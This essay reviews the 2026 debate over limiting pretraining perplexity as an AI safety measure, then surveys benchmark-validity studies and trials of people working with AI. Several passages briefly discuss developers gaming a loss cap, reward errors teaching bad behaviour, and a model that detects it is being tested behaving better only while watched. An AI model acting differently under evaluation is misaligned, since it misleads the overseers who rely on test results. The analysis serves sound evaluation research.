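In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about a proxy that could decide which models developers may build. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward it for solving problems and behaving as they want. Perplexity measures the first stage. The model reads text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Over *N* tokens, its loss, or log-perplexity, is

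$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed using this number to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation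 of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

Perplexity has advantages as a forecast because it doesn't hit a ceiling the way an exam score does, and a developer can measure it before RL begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on its own code that it had kept out of training. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

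Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with his own company's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses everything models gain from RL. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks:

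| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

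Range restriction explains part of this. The four losses in the table lie within 0.028 of each other, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable than o3, has a loss of 0.761, which is 0.141 lower than o3's. Loss and capability move together over the whole range, but a limit has to separate the leading models from one another, and loss is a poor guide to capability within such a narrow range.

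In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much open models improve without a lower loss. He used 19 reasoning models with published weights to predict a capability index from loss and release date. At a given loss, the predicted index rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says that could still be worthwhile. But his data come from a period without a cap, and developers under one would presumably put more effort into improvements it didn't cover, so progress might slow by less.

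Kaplan's second objection is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, with the incentive reversed. Developers want to look good on a leaderboard, but under a limit they would want their loss to look bad. This is easy to do, because the logarithm in the formula makes the loss infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was.

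An auditor would catch that trick, but 机器之心 lists subtler ones from Kaplan's article, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, or adding other training objectives. These could worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a developer gives up almost nothing by raising it. A developer could lower a model's capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about its tests.

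Manheim (posting as Davidmanheim, 2026) partly disagreed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. He thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. He also noted that perplexity can mislead even without cheating, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1,000 on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is easy.

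The third objection is that a cap would push developers toward smaller pretrained models with heavier RL, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous because errors in the rewards can teach bad behaviour. He cites misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models given the same later training. The scores fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and the evidence is weak because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better only while the test lasts, and its score, like a gamed benchmark score, would then make it look better than it is.

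Neither company is neutral about a rule that would bind them both. Still, Kaplan's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's loss figures, and people with no stake in either company reached similar conclusions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover judged a perplexity limit good but weaker than other ways of slowing development in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They also noted that Pachocki himself had named several of the difficulties, including comparisons between companies and progress outside pretraining.

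Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, especially when one of them is also used to sell the product. But the index is itself an average of benchmarks, so it shares their faults, and neither it nor loss directly measures whether people can still monitor and control a model.

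## Correlational studies: do higher benchmark scores go with better results elsewhere?

The gain from picking the top scorer depends on the correlation between score and outcome, and the examples so far have assumed values for it. Researchers measure it by scoring many models on both a benchmark and something closer to real use, then checking whether the two rankings agree. This is much easier than running a randomised trial, because nobody has to assign models to companies and wait for results.

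Most of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and none of the *n* models tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Suppose a benchmark ranks five models A, B, C, D, E, and the people who use them prefer the order B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Other researchers count the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, which here is eight of the ten. Unrelated rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

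### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor explained this. Language models show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites work by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models. A single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in their data, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 75%.

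Benchmarks overlap so much that researchers can often predict a model's score on one from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method for doing this. When two models' scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points, the predicted scores rank them correctly 92.1% of the time.

Part of this overlap comes from how developers build models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that models are not independent draws from a population. Developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, so later models tend to be better than early ones at every task. Developers also train models on overlapping internet text and optimise them for known benchmarks.

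Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024. Among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length, one factor explained only 64%. Newer models may therefore have more distinct strengths, but the 64% figure comes from four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

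The general factor makes correlations easy to find and hard to interpret. If two tests have nothing in common except that both depend on general ability *g*, their correlation is still

$$r_{12} = r_{1g}\, r_{2g}$$

With a correlation of 0.85 between each test and general ability, the two tests have a correlation of 0.72 with each other. A correlation of that size between a legal quiz and the quality of legal drafts might therefore have nothing to do with law. Researchers check this with a partial correlation, which removes the part that general ability explains:

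$$r_{12 \cdot g} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1g}\, r_{2g}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1g}^2)(1 - r_{2g}^2)}}$$

If the quiz and the drafts had a correlation of 0.75, the partial correlation would be only 0.10.

A benchmark that measures only general ability can still be useful to a buyer. In the embryo studies, age differences between women made the software look better at ranking embryos but didn't help choose among one woman's embryos. General ability, by contrast, does differ among the models a buyer is considering, so the benchmark can help rule out the weak ones, though it can't show which of the strong ones is unusually good at tax law.

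### Commonsense benchmarks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether a benchmark score adds any information beyond a model's general ability. They gave 23 models from six families four well-known commonsense tests, with questions such as how an everyday scene is likely to continue. They also gave the models eight tasks that need commonsense in a richer context, such as working out what a speaker implies or what a character wrongly believes. They used three further tests, of grammar, mathematics and science, to measure general ability.

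Benchmark scores clearly predicted results on two of the eight tasks. One, False Beliefs, requires keeping track of what a character thinks is true, and its correlation with the benchmark WinoGrande was 0.88. The other, TRIP, requires following how a series of actions changes physical objects. For the other six tasks, the benchmarks' predictive value was mixed or poor. On one of these, which requires working out what a speaker implies, models with higher benchmark scores did worse by one of the two measures.

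Someone choosing by these benchmarks would often have chosen the wrong model. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average, compared with 7.7 places for two unrelated rankings of 23 models. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared about one model.

Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for model size, family and the general tests, and no correlation remained statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing, because with 23 models and that many controls, a partial correlation has to be around 0.5 to reach significance even in a single test.

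A second analysis was more favorable to the commonsense benchmarks. The researchers fitted a formula to five model families and used it to predict the scores of models in the sixth. For False Beliefs, a formula based on size and the general tests did worse than guessing the average score for every model. With the commonsense scores added, it explained 48% of the variation. For TRIP, adding them raised the share explained from 4% to 45%. The commonsense benchmarks therefore seem to have incremental validity for a few closely related tasks.

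Gevers and Daelemans also tried versions of the four benchmarks with faulty questions removed or the text reworded. These versions predicted the tasks no better than the originals. The reworded WinoGrande was much worse than the original at predicting False Beliefs, with a correlation of 0.35.

The 23 models also provide less evidence than 23 independent models would, because models in the same family share training data and design. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.6. If all 23 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.81. If the models in each family were so alike that each family counted as one data point, leaving six, the interval would run from about −0.41 to 0.95. The right width is somewhere between these two.

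Some of the tasks are also very short. One has 31 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about nine points, which would hide all but a strong relationship. The models have at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and none is close to today's leading systems.

### Tests with the same label

People often choose a benchmark by its label, assuming that a "reasoning" test measures reasoning. Psychologists check such a label by comparing the test's scores with scores on other tests. The scores should correlate strongly with those from tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and less with those from tests of other things (discriminant validity). For example, at least one of two bathroom scales is faulty if they rank the same people differently by weight. A scale that ranks people exactly as a tape measure does may be measuring height rather than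 weight.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using 53 models from 31 families. They grouped the benchmarks under four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar or the answer format distorted the results.

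Benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability mostly agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with benchmarks for other capabilities. When the researchers tried to predict which questions each model would get right on knowledge and reasoning tests, assuming one shared ability worked almost as well as assuming two. A buyer who compares models on both kinds of test may therefore be measuring much the same thing twice. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

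Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Model rankings on a test of bias, refusal or unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with rankings on other tests under the same label. A model that comes first on one bias test may come last on another. Bias may be several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. But a developer that reports only one bias score tells buyers little about other kinds of bias.

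Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Averaging the two results into one safety score would hide this tradeoff, which buyers may want to decide for themselves.

Two benchmarks can also agree because researchers score them the same way. Some tests use multiple choice, while others let the model answer freely and have a second language model grade the answer. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared label did. When Desai and colleagues divided the tests only into those graded by a language model and all others, a shared label no longer predicted agreement.

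BBQ is labelled a bias test, but model rankings by accuracy on it resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

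The researchers did not remove the general factor from their correlations, and that factor could explain why the capability labels are hard to distinguish. It can't explain why safety tests disagree, because a shared factor would make them agree more. The main patterns held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

### Human preference as the outcome

The studies so far compare tests with other tests. Whether people like a model's answers is a closer stand-in for its usefulness. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site ranks the models by these votes.

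In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' LMArena rankings with their scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few examples. Models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, and the researchers argue that developers should judge models by how well they do across a wide range of tasks.

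Their evidence is thin because they plot the scores but report no correlation coefficient, so readers can't tell how weak the relationship is. The result is unsurprising, since few people use chatbots to solve grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. It is a good reason not to choose a writing assistant by its ARC-AGI score, but it doesn't show that ARC-AGI fails to measure the ability to infer new rules.

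In other studies, people tended to favour the models that scored higher on benchmarks. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers 23 models, and the one that Chatbot Arena voters ranked highest came in the top three on eight of ten benchmarks. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on school exams correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of open-ended answers in Estonian, and scores on word definitions correlated at 0.80.

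The largest such study is *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025). More than 2,000 paid annotators compared answers from four Llama 2 models with answers from an older ChatGPT model, in over 13,000 conversations. Scores on most of the 160 benchmarks had strong positive correlations with the annotators' ratings. But models with better benchmark scores tended to get worse ratings on safety and on prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers.

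Thousands of annotators make the ratings precise, but the correlations rest on only four models, which differ mainly in size. Larger models do better at most things, so almost any two measures of quality will rise together. Chance could also explain many of the matches. Schaeffer and colleagues compared 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human rating, or 8,800 pairs. Two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24, so chance alone would produce about 370 perfect matches. They warn against reading too much into their predictions.

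Average preference may also be the wrong outcome for a particular buyer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compares the individual rankings of 115 active Chatbot Arena users with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.43 by one standard method of turning votes into rankings and 0.04 by another. Both methods use the same votes, so the gap suggests that one person's votes are often too few to rank models reliably. People probably differ in what they like, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

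### Rankings that carried over

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, found much better agreement. They trained 12 prediction algorithms on patient records from two hospital datasets. Experts wrote half of the tasks to be medically meaningful, such as predicting organ failure or death. A computer generated the other half by picking a random entry, such as a test or a drug, and the algorithms had to predict whether it would appear in the patient's record within a random period.

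The algorithms ranked in nearly the same order on the random tasks, which have no medical purpose, as on the meaningful ones. Across the two kinds of task and the two datasets, the rankings agreed on 76% to 92% of pairs of algorithms. Twelve algorithms make 66 pairs, so 50 to 61 pairs were in the same order, compared with 33 expected by chance. In the larger dataset, the random and meaningful tasks agreed on 91% of pairs. The same algorithm came first in all four comparisons, and the same three came last.

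This is good evidence that an artificial test can identify the better method. A hospital with one particular task in mind has more reason for caution, because about one comparison in six on individual medical tasks went against the overall order, compared with roughly one in ten on random tasks. McDermott also helped develop the algorithm that always came first and the one that usually came second. If those two were the best adapted to the study's data format, they would win on both artificial and medical tasks, which would raise the agreement between the two sets of results.

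Pollet and McDermott also trained each algorithm from scratch on each task, so their result is most useful to a researcher choosing a method. Someone who buys a finished chatbot can't retrain it for every job and has to hope that its existing strengths match the work.

The spread of quality among the candidates probably explains part of the difference between this study and the one on commonsense. Pollet and McDermott found that the rankings agreed more at the top and bottom than in the middle, as range restriction would predict.

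Testers usually reach a model through its API, a connection that lets other software send it requests, while most people use a chat website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to seven systems both ways. Scores averaged 3.4 points lower on the website, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores fell between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%.

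The order of two models from the same company could even depend on how they were accessed. On BBQ, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that OpenAI served exactly the same model both ways, and a buyer can't confirm it either. A buyer whose staff will use the website should test the candidates there before acting on a lead of one or two points.

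### What an overall score leaves out

An overall score is a weighted average over kinds of question. If a share $w_k$ of the questions is of kind *k*, and the model gets a fraction $s_k$ of those right, the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

The makers of a benchmark choose how much weight each kind of question gets, usually through the questions they happen to collect, and a buyer's mix of questions may be different. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined the mix in six health benchmarks with 18,707 questions from the public. Managing a chronic illness was the aim of 5.5% of the questions, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to American doctors' offices. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions and text copied from medical records in 0.6%. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts, and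 nine of those came from the newer benchmarks, which include simulated conversations with a chatbot.

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions about chronic illness correctly and 90% of all others, while model B answers 85% of both kinds correctly. A scores 88% overall if 5.5% of the questions are about chronic illness, but 78% if 39% are. B scores 85% in both cases, so it ranks higher once chronic illness makes up more than a sixth of the questions.

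Rajkomar and colleagues did not test whether real models do worse on the missing topics, so their work doesn't show whether any ranking would change. Doctor visits are also an imperfect standard, since people may ask a chatbot about things they would never book an appointment for. But even a high average score can't show that a chatbot is safe for someone in a crisis if the benchmark has only nine such conversations.

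The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) examines how well the index predicts rankings on four benchmarks that were not in an earlier version of it. The index predicted the models' overall order well, with a correlation of 0.887. It predicted their particular strengths poorly, with a correlation of 0.371 for how much better or worse a model did than its general level would suggest.

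An overall score can hide traits such as a model's tendency to guess. If the score counts only right answers, a wrong guess and "I don't know" both get zero.

A bold model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest would give 18 wrong answers. A cautious model that answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 5% of the rest would give two. If only right answers count, the bold model scores ten points higher. If each wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model wins by 58 to 52. The cautious model is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. A pharmacist checking doses should certainly not prefer the bold model, though a student brainstorming for an essay might.

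### From a score to a claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka give a procedure for deciding how much a benchmark score can support. They borrow it from educational testing, where validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the test. The user states the claim precisely, lists the conditions under which the score would support it, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

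Most claims rest on several inferences. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to explain laboratory results to patients, and one model leads on a health benchmark. The hospital must first infer that the model would also lead on new questions of the same kind (generalisation). It must then infer that the lead would hold on other health benchmarks (extrapolation), and that those benchmarks represent the job of explaining results (conceptualisation). Finally, it must decide whether choosing the leader is a good rule, given how serious the different errors would be. The philosophers compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Here the weakest inference is probably conceptualisation, because few of the questions involve laboratory results.

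Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs that software must sort into 1,000 classes. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers cut the error rate from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many took this as progress in image recognition generally. When a later team collected new photographs in the same way, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Another team found that 16 models ranked almost the same on other image collections as on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept that models with better ImageNet scores tend to be better at classifying images, but they reject the broader claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on photographs in general.

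Studies of language models mostly test extrapolation, because the "outcome" they measure is usually another benchmark. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the results people want from a deployed system. Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks would not show that either predicts good work. Some researchers have tried to address this problem by building benchmarks from paid work.

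The amount of evidence needed also depends on the claim. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used years of survey data on American families to predict how their teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. When researchers redrew the sample of families used for scoring, a different model came first more than half the time. That would have mattered a great deal to someone who had to pick one of the 160 models, but it didn't matter to sociologists who wanted to know whether such outcomes are predictable, because every model did badly.

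## Randomised trials of people working with AI

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but at work a person usually decides what to ask the model and what to do with its answer. Trials that randomly assign people to different AI tools are the nearest equivalent of the embryo trials, because they measure what people and models produce together.

Most of these trials compare AI with no AI, so they measure the value of having a model at all. A company that has already decided to use AI and is choosing by benchmark score needs to know how much a stronger model improves on a weaker one. If the weaker model slows people down while the stronger one speeds them up, a trial of only the weaker one would suggest that AI doesn't help.

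Few trials compare one model with another, partly because they need more participants than trials of AI against no AI. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference being measured. If having AI changes the time a task takes by 20% and having the better model changes it by 5%, comparing the two models takes about 16 times as many people for the same certainty.

### Programmers who knew their own code

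In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the best-known trial of AI against no AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time.

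The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast that tasks would take almost 40% less time.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which may explain the lost time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also lost more time on tasks they knew well. Like the embryologists in the iDAScore trial, the programmers were hard to beat, since they had far more knowledge of their projects than the model had.

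Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often get the core of a task right on some of these projects. When its work fell short, it was usually because it lacked documentation or important tests, or broke the project's formatting rules. A benchmark that only checks whether the code works would count such an attempt as a success, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

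This trial is therefore good evidence that a strong benchmark score doesn't guarantee faster work. It provides very little evidence on whether to choose models by score, because the researchers did not assign programmers to different models. A higher-scoring model might have slowed them down less, or not at all.

Newer tools seem to have changed the result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little help. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

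Both intervals include no effect, but the true gain is probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. In the London embryo pilot, some women declined to take part because they would rather pay for the test than risk going without it.

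Suppose, for example, that AI saves programmers 10% of their time on the tasks they submit, which make up four fifths of their work, and 50% on the fifth they hold back. The trial would report a saving of 10%, but the saving over all their work would be 18%. The lower pay in the second experiment ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made people choosier too. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

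METR (2026) calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025 and is redesigning the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the context. To explore what the missing people and tasks might have added, it uses inputs deliberately chosen to favour a high answer and arrives at about 20%.

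People's own estimates are much higher. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These are estimates of value, which can differ from speed because AI may let people take on work they would otherwise have skipped. But METR's staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group. A company that chooses between models by asking its staff which one makes them faster should expect similar errors.

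### Members of the public with a medical question

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford studied 1,298 people in the UK with no special medical knowledge. They gave each person written descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

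When the models were given the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either question.

Users often gave the model only part of the description, and in roughly a third of conversations its replies included no relevant condition. When they did include one, they usually listed other possibilities too, and users often failed to pick out the right one.

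An exam question has neither problem, because it supplies all the facts and the model's answer is final. The loss of accuracy between model and user also limits how much a better exam score can help users. If the model is 94.9% accurate alone and its users are 34.5% accurate, the users' accuracy is about 36% of the model's. At the same ratio, a model that was right every time would raise the users' accuracy by less than two percentage points.

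The loss could shrink, because a model with the same medical knowledge could help people much more if it asked about the missing symptoms and stated one clear recommendation. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but the trial still shows that a medical exam can fail to measure much of what a user needs. The participants were also acting out a case they had read, whereas someone who is really ill knows the symptoms at first hand and has more reason to follow the advice.

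### Clinicians in Nairobi

Professionals may be better at using a model's advice, particularly if they receive it without having to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool called AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians, and the researchers compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. The study assigned groups of visits, not individual patients, and several of its researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool.

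AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes in the background. A green mark means no concern, yellow means advice the clinician may open, and red means a warning the clinician must read before going on. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. By the researchers' figures, the tool prevented a treatment error in one in every 14 visits, which implies treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it.

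The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. One could read this as another case of a proxy improving without a change in the outcome.

That reading goes too far, because the study was too small to settle the question. A fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a relative reduction of about 12%, close to the reduction in treatment errors. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 patients in each group, and more than that because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The whole study had fewer than 40,000 visits, which would not have been enough even if every patient had been reached by phone. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which leaves little room for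 any tool to improve this outcome.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that developers train and test medical AI mostly on intermediate tasks, such as diagnosis, and on expert opinion, and seldom on what happened to real patients after treatment. Unlike most studies, the Penda study recorded both kinds of evidence. Its error counts are good evidence that clinicians made better decisions, but not yet that patients recovered more often.

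Physicians who reviewed the records found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer when it did the review. A developer that relied on the AI reviewer would have reported a much larger benefit from the same visits.

Much of the benefit came from fitting the tool into the clinicians' routine. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. For the new version, Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it, so Penda moved the check earlier. The drop in errors also grew once managers encouraged clinicians to use the tool.

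Penda found that models that reason at length before answering do better on difficult health questions, but it gave priority to speed when choosing a model because a warning that arrives after the decision is of little use. Choosing the top scorer on a medical benchmark could therefore have made the tool worse.

### Professionals with weaker and stronger models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, ran two of the few experiments that vary which model people use. In both, Merali randomly assigned each person to use one of 13 language models or no AI. Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is itself a proxy for ability, but models trained with hundreds or thousands of times more compute generally score higher on benchmarks.

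The clearest evidence that a better model helps comes from translators. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professionals translate short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. The largest model they used was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI help cut the average time per task from about ten minutes to seven. Each tenfold increase in the model's compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised expert graders' ratings by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 16.1%.

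The stronger models mostly helped the slower translators. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time of the slower half by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. A translation agency with very experienced staff may therefore gain much less than average from paying for a better model.

The difference between neighbouring models is also small. The translation results imply that doubling a model's compute would shorten a seven-minute task by about 3.7%, or some 15 seconds. When a buyer is choosing between two leading models, the difference in compute is usually closer to twofold than to a hundredfold.

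The later experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), found much less. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as testing a hypothesis or checking a consultant's report against its sources. The headline result is that each year of model progress cut the time by 8%. But this calculation counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so it mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having a newer model. Even if all 13 models had saved the same amount of time, the fitted line would still slope down, because the people without AI are at its left-hand end.

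The comparison among AI users alone avoids this problem. In it, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, with a confidence interval from 16% less to 6% more. This result is consistent with a gain as large as the translators' or with no gain.

The 81% gain in earnings per minute that Merali reports from having any AI is also doubtful. The divisor, $0.69, appears to be the figure for one reference task, not the control group's average. The control group's plain average, in the same table, is $0.98, which makes the gain about 50%. Even that is far larger than the change in time taken, a statistically insignificant fall of less than two minutes. Averaging earnings per minute gives great weight to people who finish quickly. If two people each earn $15, one in 10 minutes and the other in 50, their rates average $0.90 a minute, although together they earned $30 in an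 hour, or $0.50 a minute.

Merali also had the models answer alone on writing and analysis tasks that needed no other software. A tenfold increase in compute raised the quality grade of their answers by 0.51 points out of seven, and the best models averaged more than 6. People without AI averaged 3.52, and people with AI averaged about 4.35, whether they had a weak model or a strong one.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
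|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
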